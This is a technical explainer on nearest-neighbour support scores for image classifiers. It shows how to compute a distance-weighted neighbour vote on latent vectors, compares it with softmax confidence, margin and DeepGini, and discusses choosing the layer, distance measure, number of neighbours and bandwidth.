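# Nearest-neighbour support scores: judging a classifier's predictions by the labels of similar training examples

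## Why a classifier's prediction can be checked against its training examples

A nearest-neighbour support score is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a classifier's prediction for an input agrees with the labels of the most similar examples in its training data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs by animal species, or scans into healthy and diseased. Most image classifiers are now deep neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of examples labelled by people. The support score is computed after training by finding the K training examples most similar to the new input and calculating the share that have the predicted label, with closer examples given more weight.

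Such a check is useful because nobody knows the true label of a new input until a person supplies it, and paying people to label inputs is expensive. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) mention in *DeepGini* that labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures in more than 20,000 categories, took over 49,000 workers about nine years. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) argues in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model which cannot predict correctly should somehow signal "I don't know", but adds that most models in practical use lack this ability.

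### From an input to a probability

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters as 3,072 numbers. The list is usually much shorter by the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. In ResNet-18, a common image network, it has 512 numbers. This list is the input's latent vector, z. The final layer computes one raw score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the entries of z. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

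A formula called softmax then converts the logits s into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a network that classifies photographs as cats, dogs or foxes produces the logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0 for one photograph. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the softmax probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The largest, 0.6, is the softmax confidence.

The formula does not guarantee that a confidence of 0.6 means a 60% chance that the animal is a cat. Doubling all three logits changes the exponentials to 36, 9 and 1, which raises the confidence to 0.78, although the prediction is still "cat" and the classes keep their order.

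Training tends to make a network overconfident. It reduces a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising confidence. This does no harm on the training examples, where the answers are right, but it also raises confidence in wrong answers on new inputs. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an older 5-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images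 rose, so the network's probabilities got worse even as its accuracy improved.

However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image networks such as ConvNeXt are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a gap of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and a gap of 0.038. A softmax value of 0.8 can therefore mean different things in two networks, and one cannot tell from the value alone whether it is too high or too low.

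Softmax has another problem that rescaling cannot fix. It divides a total of 1 among the classes the network knows, so one class scores highest even when the input belongs to none of them. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst gave pictures of the letters A to J to a network trained only on handwritten digits. Every prediction had to be wrong, yet the softmax confidence was medium to high for a large share of the images.

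### Three scores from the output alone

Softmax confidence is the simplest of three scores computed from the network's output alone. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed for choosing test inputs, is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It equals the chance that two classes drawn independently at random from the softmax probabilities differ. A high DeepGini value signals risk, as does a low softmax confidence or margin.

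For the photograph above, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the softmax confidence is 0.6 and the margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. DeepGini is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. Two other outputs are worth setting beside it:

| Softmax probabilities | Softmax confidence | Margin | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

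The first two outputs tie on softmax confidence. Margin rates the first as riskier because its top two probabilities are closer together, while DeepGini rates the second as riskier because its probability is more spread out. With only two classes, all three scores put inputs in the same order.

How much the choice of score matters depends on what is measured. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, trained 32,200 models and found that plain softmax confidence performed as well as DeepGini. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, counted faults, meaning distinct root causes, which they estimated by clustering the misclassified inputs. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, the 100 that DeepGini ranked riskiest exposed 68 faults, compared with 65 for softmax confidence and 48 for margin. One possible reason is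 that margin ranks near-ties first, and these mostly involve a few pairs of easily confused classes, so many of the images expose the same fault.

All three scores share a weakness, shown in the last row of the table. The prediction in that row would count as safe under each score even if it were wrong, because they are all computed from the same list of probabilities. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside that list.

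### Ranking and calibration

People want two different things from a confidence score, and a score can be good at one and bad at the other.

Ranking means ordering inputs by how likely the classifier is to be wrong about them. A team with 10,000 unlabelled test images and the money to label 100 of them wants the most likely mistakes at the top of the list. Only the order of the scores matters for this purpose. Squaring every softmax confidence, for example, changes 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25 but leaves the ranking the same.

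Calibration means that the stated confidence matches the observed accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A hospital that passes every scan below 95% confidence to a doctor needs calibrated confidence, and if it used the squared values, it would send the doctor far too many scans.

A well-calibrated score can still rank inputs badly. If a network is right 90% of the time, a score that assigns 0.9 to every input is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which inputs to label. Feng and colleagues use DeepGini only to sort inputs, and its values are not probabilities of error. For the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DeepGini is 0.54, but if those probabilities are right, the chance that "cat" is wrong is 40%.

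Even a perfectly calibrated network makes confident mistakes. Among 1,000 predictions made with 0.99 confidence, about ten are wrong, and softmax confidence cannot separate those ten from the other 990. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated its classifiers before searching for confident errors, so that the errors it found would not simply result from inflated probabilities. A second score is useful if it can identify some of the errors that softmax confidence cannot.

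### Asking the neighbours

The training set is an obvious source for such a score. A trained network predicts from its weights alone, without the training examples, but their labels are still available and people have vouched for them. Papernot and Frosst give the example of a doctor who reads a diagnosis from a machine-learning system. Knowing which earlier patients' records support the diagnosis would help the doctor avoid trusting the system blindly or distrusting it altogether.

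Nearest-neighbour voting is the simplest way to consult the examples. It measures the distance from the new input to every training example, takes the K closest, and counts their labels. A class's share of the vote is the number of those neighbours with its label, divided by K. If the photograph that the network called a cat has three cats and seven dogs among its ten nearest neighbours, the vote for "cat" is 0.3, half the softmax confidence, and "dog" wins. This disagreement makes the photograph a good candidate for a second look, though it does not prove the network wrong.

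Which training examples are closest to an input depends on how distance is measured. Pixel distance is a poor guide to content. Moving a picture of a dog a few pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel, while pictures of a white cat and a white dog on the same sofa may match almost everywhere. Latent vectors are better suited to the comparison, because training has shaped them to keep what separates the classes and discard much of the rest. The final layer also receives only the latent vector z, so two inputs with nearly the same latent vector get nearly the same class scores. If training examples labelled "dog" surround an input that the network classifies as a cat, then the network does not separate those dogs well from cats, whatever its softmax confidence.

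Nearest-neighbour voting is much older than deep learning. Lenz, Bollaert and Cornelis (2023), in *A unified weighting framework for evaluating nearest neighbour classification*, trace its first formal statement to Fix and Hodges in 1951. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved the best-known guarantee, that with unlimited training data, copying the label of the single nearest neighbour gives at most twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. As examples fill the space, the nearest one gets so close to the input that its label is effectively a second random draw from the same probabilities. If 90% of the inputs at that spot are cats and 10% are dogs, the two draws differ, and the copied label is wrong, with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The best possible classifier always answers "cat" and is wrong 10% of the time. DeepGini for the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 is also 0.18, by the same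 arithmetic, but it takes those probabilities from the network's own output, whereas the neighbour's label comes from the data.

Dudani (1976), in *The Distance-Weighted k-Nearest-Neighbor Rule*, proposed giving closer neighbours more weight in the vote. In one version, the weight falls linearly from 1 for the nearest neighbour to 0 for the Kth. Lenz and colleagues recount the dispute over whether this helps. Bailey and Jain showed that the advantage in Dudani's experiment came from counting every tied vote as an error, and they proved that with unlimited data no weighting can beat an unweighted vote. Macleod and colleagues replied that with finite data some weightings do have lower error. Weighting seems to help in practice. When Lenz and colleagues compared the alternatives on 85 real datasets, nearest-neighbour classification did best with weighted votes.

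Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, applied weighted voting in the penultimate layer to judge the network's prediction instead of replacing it. Their score is the share of the neighbours' total weight that falls on examples with the predicted label, and each neighbour's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 would be guessing). For an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, the neighbour score reached 0.789, below the 0.833 of entropy, a measure of how spread out the softmax probabilities are. When they added a term to the training loss that pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, the neighbour score rose to 0.853, compared with 0.837 for entropy.

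The neighbours' vote may have performed poorly on the ordinary network because it mostly repeats what the softmax output already shows. A network that has fitted its training set places almost every training example on the correct side of its decision boundaries. An input's neighbours then disagree with the prediction mainly when the input lies close to a boundary, where the softmax confidence is often already low. The vote adds more information when distances in the latent space reflect real similarity, which ordinary training encourages but does not directly require.

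Two more methods followed in 2018. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors uses neighbours at several layers, and the trust score compares distances to different classes. In *Calibrated neighborhood aware confidence measure for deep metric learning*, Karpusha, Yun and Fehervari (2020) introduced NED ("Normalized sum of Exponential of the Distances"), in which a neighbour's weight falls exponentially with its squared distance. They designed it to produce calibrated probabilities for deep metric learning, where the aim of training is to make distances between latent vectors meaningful.

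Software testers have since adopted NED for ranking. DATIS (2024) uses it to decide which test inputs people should label, and CAFD (2026) feeds it into a model that predicts failures. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compute it on the penultimate layer of standard image classifiers. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's similar score had trailed entropy on this kind of network, so success in metric learning may not carry over.

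## Computing the support score step by step

Computing NED requires a trained classifier, its labelled training set and two settings: the number of neighbours, K, and the bandwidth τ, which Karpusha and colleagues call T. The bandwidth sets how fast a neighbour's weight falls with distance.

Most of the work happens once, after training. Run every training example through the network and store its latent vector zᵢ with its true label yᵢ. These pairs form the reference set. Each new input then takes four steps:

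1. Run the input through the network and keep its latent vector z and its predicted class c.
2. Find the K stored vectors closest to z.
3. Give each of them the weight wᵢ = exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / τ). The squared distance ‖z − zᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors.
4. Add up the weights of the neighbours whose true label is c, and divide by the total weight of all K neighbours.

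As a formula:

support = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[yᵢ = c] / Σᵢ wᵢ

Both sums run over the K neighbours, and 1[yᵢ = c] equals 1 if the neighbour's label is c and 0 otherwise. A neighbour at distance 0 has weight 1, and every additional τ of squared distance divides the weight by about 2.72. Because τ is measured in squared distance, if every latent vector is doubled, τ must be four times as large to give the same score.

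```
# Once, after training
for each training example i:
    Z[i] = latent vector of example i
    Y[i] = true label of example i

# For each new input x
z = latent vector of x
c = class the network predicts for x
find the K rows of Z nearest to z
d[1..K] = their squared distances from z
y[1..K] = their true labels

m = smallest of d[1..K]
w[k] = exp(-(d[k] - m) / τ)    for k = 1..K
support = (sum of w[k] where y[k] = c) / (sum of all w[k])
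log_total_weight = log(sum of all w[k]) - m / τ
```

The pseudocode subtracts the smallest squared distance, m, before taking exponentials so that the weights don't all round to zero. This multiplies every weight by the same number, so the support does not change. Without the subtraction, if τ = 0.5 and all K neighbours are at a squared distance of 100, each weight is exp(−200), which a 32-bit number rounds to zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. The last line recovers the logarithm of the total weight, which the division in the score discards. Keeping it helps distinguish an input far from all its neighbours from one close to them, since both can have the same support.

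The neighbours' labels must be the true ones, not the network's predictions. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, Nearest Neighbor Smoothing, which averages the network's output probabilities over similar test inputs. This method doesn't need labels for the neighbours, but if the network makes the same mistake on all of them, the average repeats it.

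An input from the training set must not count as its own neighbour, because it would appear at distance 0 with weight 1 and add to the support for its own label. This problem arises in CAFD because Abbasishahkoo and colleagues train its failure predictor on the classifier's training inputs.

A reference set of 50,000 vectors with 512 entries each takes about 100 megabytes at four bytes per entry. ImageNet's usual training set has 1,281,167 images, and ResNet-101 produces 2,048 entries for each, so the vectors take about 10.5 gigabytes. Comparing every new input with all of these vectors is slow. For large datasets, *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) uses a graph index called HNSW, which finds close neighbours without checking every example. The *DATIS* repository, which accompanies *Distance-Aware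 Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), has working code, including a demonstration on handwritten digits.

### A worked example

Suppose the network predicts "cat" for a photograph, and K = 5 and τ = 0.5. The five nearest training examples are:

| Neighbour | True label | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.2 | 0.670 |
| 2 | dog | 0.5 | 0.368 |
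| 3 | cat | 0.9 | 0.165 |
| 4 | dog | 1.0 | 0.135 |
| 5 | dog | 1.6 | 0.041 |

The total weight is about 1.38, and the two cats account for 0.670 + 0.165 = 0.835 of it. The support for "cat" is therefore 0.835 / 1.38, or about 0.61. An unweighted vote would give "cat" 2/5 = 0.40, and "dog" would win. The weights reverse the result because the nearest cat has almost half of the total weight. If that one example had the label "dog", the support for "cat" would fall to 0.12.

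The bandwidth τ controls how much more weight the nearest examples get. With τ = 5, the five weights are nearly equal and the support is 0.42, close to the unweighted vote. With τ = 0.05, the nearest cat has almost all the weight and the support is above 0.99.

Steep weights are especially useful when classes are small. Stanford Online Products, one of the datasets on which Karpusha and colleagues tested NED, has only 2 to 12 images of each product. With K = 50, an unweighted vote for the right product could never exceed 12/50 = 0.24. With exponential weights, two or three very close images can hold nearly all the weight, so the score can approach 1.

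### Deriving the formula from Bayes' rule

The arithmetic alone gives no reason to read 0.61 as a probability. Karpusha and colleagues supply one by deriving the formula as an estimate of P(c | z), the probability that an input with latent vector z belongs to class c. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(c | z) = p(z | c) · P(c) / p(z)

Here P(c) is the share of all inputs that belong to class c, p(z | c) is the density of that class's latent vectors around z, and p(z) is the density of all latent vectors there. All three are unknown, so the derivation estimates them from the training set.

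For P(c) it uses the class's frequency, N_c / N, where N_c of the N training examples have label c. For p(z | c) it uses a kernel density estimate. This places a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each latent vector of the class and averages the heights of the bumps at z:

p(z | c) ≈ (1 / N_c) · Σ g(z − zᵢ), summed over the examples with label c

Multiplying the two estimates cancels N_c and leaves (1 / N) · Σ g(z − zᵢ). The formula therefore needs no separate term for class frequency, because a class with more examples contributes more bumps. Since p(z) is the sum of these products over all classes, dividing by it gives

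P(c | z) ≈ (sum of g over examples with label c) / (sum of g over all examples)

Karpusha and colleagues use a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, kernel, which they assume is equally wide in every direction and has the same variance α for every class. The height at z of the bump centred at zᵢ is then a constant times exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2α). The constant cancels in the division, and replacing 2α with τ gives the weight in the procedure above. The final step sets the weights of all but the K nearest examples to zero.

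These exponential weights are correct only if the kernel is Gaussian, although Karpusha and colleagues call them the correct ones, in contrast to the linear weights of earlier methods. Another common kernel, the Epanechnikov, gives each neighbour a weight of 1 minus the ratio of its squared distance to a squared radius. If the squared radius is 2, the five neighbours above get weights of 0.90, 0.75, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.20, and the support for "cat" is 0.50. The derivation explains what the score estimates but does not establish that a Gaussian kernel suits a given network.

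### What breaks when an assumption fails

The derivation assumes that classes are as common among new inputs as they are in the training set. Karpusha and colleagues call such a dataset "balanced", although the classes need not be equal in size. If 75% of the training examples are cats and 25% are dogs, but new inputs will contain equal numbers of each, the score gives cats too much weight. The correction multiplies each neighbour's weight by its class's expected share of new inputs divided by its share of the training set. The factors are 0.50/0.75 = 2/3 for cats and 0.50/0.25 = 2 for dogs. In the worked example, support for "cat" drops from 0.61 to 0.34, so "dog" now has more support from the same five neighbours. The correction requires at least a rough estimate of the class shares among new inputs.

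Using one bandwidth for all classes causes errors when some classes cluster much more tightly than others. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space, cats might form a tight cluster with variance 0.1 while dogs are spread out with variance 1. If an input's neighbours are one cat at a squared distance of 1.5 and one dog at a squared distance of 2, the support for "cat" is 0.73 with τ = 0.5 for both classes. If each class has its own kernel width, the support falls to 0.01, because cats almost never lie that far from other cats, whereas dogs often lie that far from other dogs.

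Separate widths are hard to use in a real network, however. Karpusha and colleagues' general formula divides each class's weights by its variance raised to the power of half the number of dimensions. In a 512-dimensional latent space, if one class's variance is 10% smaller than another's, this division makes its weights roughly 500 billion times as large as the other's, before accounting for distance. A small error in estimating a variance could therefore decide the vote.

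In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a class may consist of several clusters and that rare classes may be poorly represented. Their method, DuFP, also combines class densities with training-set frequencies using Bayes' rule, but it adapts the neighbourhood to each class instead of using a fixed bandwidth. For each class, it measures the distance from the input needed to reach a set fraction of that class's examples. A shorter distance means a higher density. The density still depends on the distance raised to the power of the number of dimensions, so small differences in distance become very large differences in density. DuFP therefore takes logarithms before combining its scores.

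The assumption of equal width in every direction also depends on how the network was trained. Karpusha and colleagues justify it by saying their metric-learning models treat the entries of the latent vector as independent and properly normalised. An ordinary classifier may not meet this condition. If one entry varies ten times as much as another, it contributes about a hundred times as much to the squared distance and can largely determine which examples count as neighbours.

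Cutting the sum off at K is safe only if the remaining examples have little total weight, and many small weights can add up. Suppose that just beyond the five neighbours in the worked example there are 100 dogs at a squared distance of 2. Each has a weight of only 0.018, but together they have 1.83, more than the five neighbours combined. Including them would reduce the support for "cat" from 0.61 to 0.26. Computing the score again with a larger K is a simple way to check for this. If the score changes much, the original is not a close approximation to the full formula.

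### The same formula as kernel regression

The formula is older than NED. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed estimating a quantity at a given point by averaging nearby observations, giving closer ones more weight. For example, this method can estimate the price of a house from the prices of similar houses. It can also estimate the probability of "cat" if each observation is 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. The weighted average is then the share of the weight that falls on cats, which is the support score.

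*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) applied Nadaraya-Watson regression to labels in a space learned by a neural network, two years before NED. Kotelevskii and colleagues later used the same estimator on the latent vectors of trained networks. They also limited it to the K nearest neighbours, mainly to save computation.

Regression gives a second justification for the score. It requires the probability of each class to change little across the neighbourhood that carries most of the weight, but it doesn't need a good estimate of each class's density, which is hard to obtain in hundreds of dimensions. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (Murali, Rojas and Baumann, 2026) makes this argument precise by splitting the error of a Nadaraya-Watson classifier into two parts.

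One part is bias, which arises because the neighbours are some distance from the input. If the probability of "cat" changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, and the kernel gives no weight to examples more than 0.5 units away, the bias is at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The other part is sampling error, which arises because each neighbour supplies one label rather than a probability. Murali and colleagues' limit on this error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the total weight, so four times the weight about halves the limit.

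These limits do not carry over directly to NED. They assume a kernel that falls to zero at a fixed distance, which a Gaussian never does, and a known maximum rate of change in the class probabilities. They are still a reason to report the total weight with the score, since a support of 0.61 is much less reliable when it rests on very little weight.

### From voting to checking a vote

Karpusha and colleagues designed NED to make predictions as well as score them. Their algorithm computes the support for every class, predicts the class with the most support, and reports that support as the confidence. The network supplies only the latent vectors. This suits metric learning, where a model may have to recognise categories that were absent from its training data and for which it has no output.

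DATIS and CAFD use the formula only to check the prediction made by the network's output layer. DATIS then compares the support for the predicted class with the highest support among the other classes. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues note in their account of DATIS that the predicted class may not have the highest support.

Checking a prediction in this way also predates NED. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's score is one example, and another is *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty* (2019), which counted how many neighbours had the network's predicted label and gave such information to a second model that predicted errors. The neighbours of misclassified inputs more often had labels that differed from the network's prediction, and tended to be farther away.

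The score should be read differently when the neighbours are used to check a prediction rather than to make one. When they are used to make the prediction, the confidence can be very low only if they have many different labels. With two labels, the predicted label always has at least half the weight. When the prediction comes from another model, the score can be anything from 0 to 1. In the worked example, "cat" also has the most weight among the neighbours, at 0.61. If the network had predicted "fox", the same neighbours and weights would have given a support score of 0.

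The reference set also differs from the one in Karpusha and colleagues' experiments. Their test categories did not occur in the training data, so the network had not been trained on either the reference examples or the inputs it had to recognise. A team checking an ordinary classifier usually takes the reference set from the classifier's own training data. The network has already fitted those examples, so their latent vectors may form neater clusters than those of new inputs, but the derivation assumes that both come from the same distribution. A support of 0.9 may therefore not mean a 90% chance of being right, even if the score was well calibrated in metric learning.

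The neighbours and the output layer seldom disagree in a well-trained deep network. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) compared a network's predictions with a vote of the 30 nearest training examples in its last hidden layer, using three image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the deepest network, the two agreed on nearly every test image. Agreement fell when the researchers made the network overfit by training it on less data and removing the usual safeguards.

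*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) found that the full softmax output on CIFAR-10 was also close to the distribution of the neighbours' labels. But it chose K separately for each image to make the two match as closely as possible, which exaggerates the similarity.

Cohen and colleagues also found that the neighbours' vote was as accurate as the network. This means that when the two disagree, the network is wrong at least half the time, because each must be right equally often in these cases and they cannot both be right. If the network classifies 95% of 10,000 inputs correctly and agrees with the neighbours on 98%, the 200 disagreements would include at least 100 of its 500 errors. But at least 300 errors would be among the agreements, where most of the neighbours vote for the same wrong class as the network.

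A support score of 0, the most extreme disagreement, means that none of the K nearest training examples has the predicted label. The prediction can still be right. If the score counted all training examples instead of only the K nearest, every class with at least one example would have some support. The strength of the evidence also depends on K. Suppose the prediction has a 10% chance of being right, and each neighbour independently has the same chance of having the predicted label. The score would then be 0 in 59% of cases with five neighbours, but in only 0.5% with fifty.

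When the score is 0, "dog" is a strong alternative to the network's prediction if all the neighbours are dogs close to the input. If the neighbours instead belong to many classes, or are all far away, they give little indication of what the right answer might be.

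## Choosing the layer, distance, number of neighbours and bandwidth

The worked example took five neighbours and their distances as given. In a real network, both depend on the layer that supplies the latent vectors, on whether those vectors keep their original lengths, and on which stored examples the search covers. K and τ determine how much each neighbour counts. No single setting suits every network, so it is best to test the choices on labelled examples outside the training set.

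### Which layer to use

The vectors usually come from the penultimate layer, as in CAFD and DuFP, because training has separated the classes most fully there and the vectors are short. In a ResNet-18 adapted to 32×32-pixel images, an early layer outputs 64 maps of 32×32 values, or 65,536 numbers, while the penultimate layer outputs 512. Storing the vectors for 50,000 training examples would take about 13 gigabytes for the early layer and 0.1 gigabytes for the penultimate layer.

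An earlier layer keeps details that later layers discard, and some of those details might show that an input resembles dogs even though the network classifies it as a cat. But distances in an early layer also depend on background and lighting, which often have little to do with the label.

Using a layer beyond the penultimate one can also make results worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which used neighbour distances to recognise inputs from outside the training classes, compared the penultimate layer with a projection head, a small extra network that some training methods attach to it. The penultimate layer did better on every test dataset, probably because the projection head's much lower-dimensional vectors hold less information.

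The latent vectors can come from a different network. Mandelbaum and Weinshall took pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-100 and measured how often a correct prediction scored higher than a wrong one. With two ordinary networks, each using its own latent space, the figure was 0.775 for the neighbour score and 0.844 for entropy. Checking an ordinary network's predictions in the latent space of a network trained with the added distance term raised the neighbour score's figure to 0.876. A second network may help because it doesn't make all the same mistakes, but training and running it takes extra computation.

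### Raw or length-normalised vectors

Normalising a latent vector means dividing it by its length, so that only its direction remains. This can change which examples are nearest. Suppose an input has the latent vector (2, 1), a stored cat has (6, 3) and a stored dog has (3, 0). The squared distance is 20 to the cat and 2 to the dog, so the dog is nearer. After normalisation, the squared distance is 0 to the cat, because its vector points in the same direction as the input's, and 0.21 to the dog, so the cat is nearer.

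Doubling the length of z doubles every logit, apart from any constant terms in the final layer, and so raises the softmax confidence. Normalising z therefore removes information about length that softmax confidence already reflects, which may be an advantage if the support score is combined with it.

The strongest evidence for normalising comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, normalising reduced the rate at which unfamiliar inputs were mistaken for familiar ones by 61.05%. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that leaving it out raised the average rate by 66.2 percentage points on ImageNet, although the method did not use normalisation on smaller datasets.

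These results may not carry over to support scores. Methods of this kind judge an input by how far away its neighbours are, so vector length affects the result directly. Support only compares an input's neighbours with each other. Expanding the squared distance shows what is left:

‖z − zᵢ‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖zᵢ‖² − 2 z·zᵢ

Here z·zᵢ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The term ‖z‖² is the same for every neighbour, so it cancels when the score divides by the total weight. The input's length still affects the last term, and a longer z makes the weights differ more, much as a smaller τ would. Normalising the vectors removes this effect, so τ works the same way for every input. Li and colleagues normalise them in DuFP. This is a reasonable default, but trying both versions on held-out data takes little work.

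### Euclidean or cosine distance

Once the vectors are normalised, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance makes no difference to which neighbours are nearest. Both lengths are then 1, and z·zᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the expansion above becomes

‖z − zᵢ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A larger cosine always means a smaller Euclidean distance. For example, cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 correspond to squared distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. Cosine distance, usually defined as 1 − cos θ, is half the squared Euclidean distance, so using it in the NED formula gives the same support if τ is also halved.

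The two distances can give different results on unnormalised vectors, as in the cat and dog example above. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so choosing it has the same effect as normalising the vectors first.

### How many neighbours

Karpusha and colleagues found that the accuracy of NED's predictions rose with K and then levelled off, whereas an unweighted vote, which gives every neighbour the same influence, got worse when K was large. They attribute the levelling off to NED's exponential weights, which are close to zero for distant examples. Once K covers all the examples with noticeable weight, adding more changes almost nothing.

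This makes K easy to choose only if τ is small compared with the differences in squared distance. With a large τ, NED behaves like the unweighted vote, so K and τ have to be set together. The experiments measured how well the neighbours predict labels in metric learning, which differs from how well they detect another model's errors.

Other results suggest that a wide range of K works. Mandelbaum and Weinshall could set K as high as the number of training examples per class (500 in CIFAR-100), and K = 50 often performed just as well. In *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, K made little difference to the error-predicting model on ImageNet as long as the model also received the softmax confidence. Without that input, performance depended strongly on K and declined when K was very large.

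*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* suggests setting K to 1% of the reference set. That is 500 for CIFAR-100, the size of a class, and about 12,800 for ImageNet, ten times the average class size. On ImageNet, at least 90% of the neighbours would therefore typically have a label other than the predicted one. Such a K may suit a method that measures only distance, but a support score would depend entirely on τ to down-weight the extra neighbours.

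K = 50 is a practical starting value to compare with K = 10 and K = 200, refitting τ for each. If the results are similar, the smallest K is preferable because it needs the least computation.

### What the bandwidth does

The table below extends the earlier comparison of bandwidths for the five neighbours in the worked example and adds the effective number of neighbours, which is the squared total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. This number is 5 when all five neighbours have equal weight and 1 when a single neighbour has all the weight.

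| τ | Nearest neighbour's share of the weight | Effective number of neighbours | Support for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| very large | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.40 |

As τ approaches 0, the nearest neighbour gets all the weight and the support score approaches 0 or 1. As τ grows without limit, every weight approaches 1 and the score approaches the unweighted vote, which is 2/5 here.

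Whether a given τ is small depends on the network. If the squared distances to an input's neighbours run from 100 to 120, then with τ = 0.5 a neighbour at 110 has only about two billionths of the weight of the one at 100. The score then depends almost entirely on the nearest neighbour, even if K is 50. With normalised vectors, the weights can instead be too similar. Squared distances between these vectors never exceed 4, and in a ResNet, whose penultimate-layer entries are never negative, they never exceed 2. In that case, with τ = 5, the nearest possible neighbour would have only about 1.5 times the weight of the farthest.

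A value of τ from another network is therefore of little use. Yet Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that CAFD uses the default τ suggested in the NED paper, which gives no numerical default. That paper describes T, its symbol for τ, as a parameter to be tuned, and mentions T = 1 only to point out that the formula then becomes a softmax of the negative squared distances. Anyone reproducing CAFD would have to find the value in its code or fit a new one.

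Mandelbaum and Weinshall's score weights each neighbour by exp(−distance), with no bandwidth and without squaring the distance. Dividing the distance by a typical value, such as the mean, made the results worse, although they had expected it to help. This is possibly because their added training term pushed different classes up to 25 units apart, so the unscaled weights already fell steeply and dividing by the mean flattened them. They also found that counting the neighbours with the predicted label performed comparably, which suggests that for ranking errors the exact weights may matter less than the latent space.

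DuFP's neighbourhoods shrink where data are dense and widen where they are sparse, so it has no fixed bandwidth. When Li and colleagues replaced its density estimate with a kernel density estimate, the kind used to derive NED, DuFP ranked errors less well in every setting they tested. This is a reason to be cautious about using one τ everywhere, although the comparison did not include the NED score itself.

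### Fitting the bandwidth

Karpusha and colleagues choose τ by minimising the negative log-likelihood, the same loss that commonly trains the classifier. For n labelled examples it is

L(τ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(τ)

where pᵢ(τ) is the support for example i's true label. High support for the right label costs almost nothing, while very low support for it costs a great deal.

Suppose ten held-out photographs, nine of cats and one of a dog, all have neighbours with the labels and distances in the worked example. With τ = 0.05, each cat has a support of 0.998 and so a loss of 0.002, but the dog has a loss of 6.0, and the average loss is 0.60. The average is 0.54 with τ = 0.5 and 0.83 with τ = 5, so 0.5 fits best of the three. If only five of the ten were cats, τ = 5 would be slightly better than 0.5, because the photographs would be as mixed as the flatter vote implies.

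The fit is cheap because τ does not affect which neighbours are nearest. It takes these steps:

1. Find the K nearest reference examples for each held-out example, and store their squared distances and labels.
2. For each held-out example, subtract the smallest squared distance from the largest, and take the median of these gaps.
3. Compute L(τ) for values from a hundredth of that median to ten times it, doubling each time.
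4. Try more values around the best one.

In the worked example the gap is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, so the search would run from 0.014 to 14.

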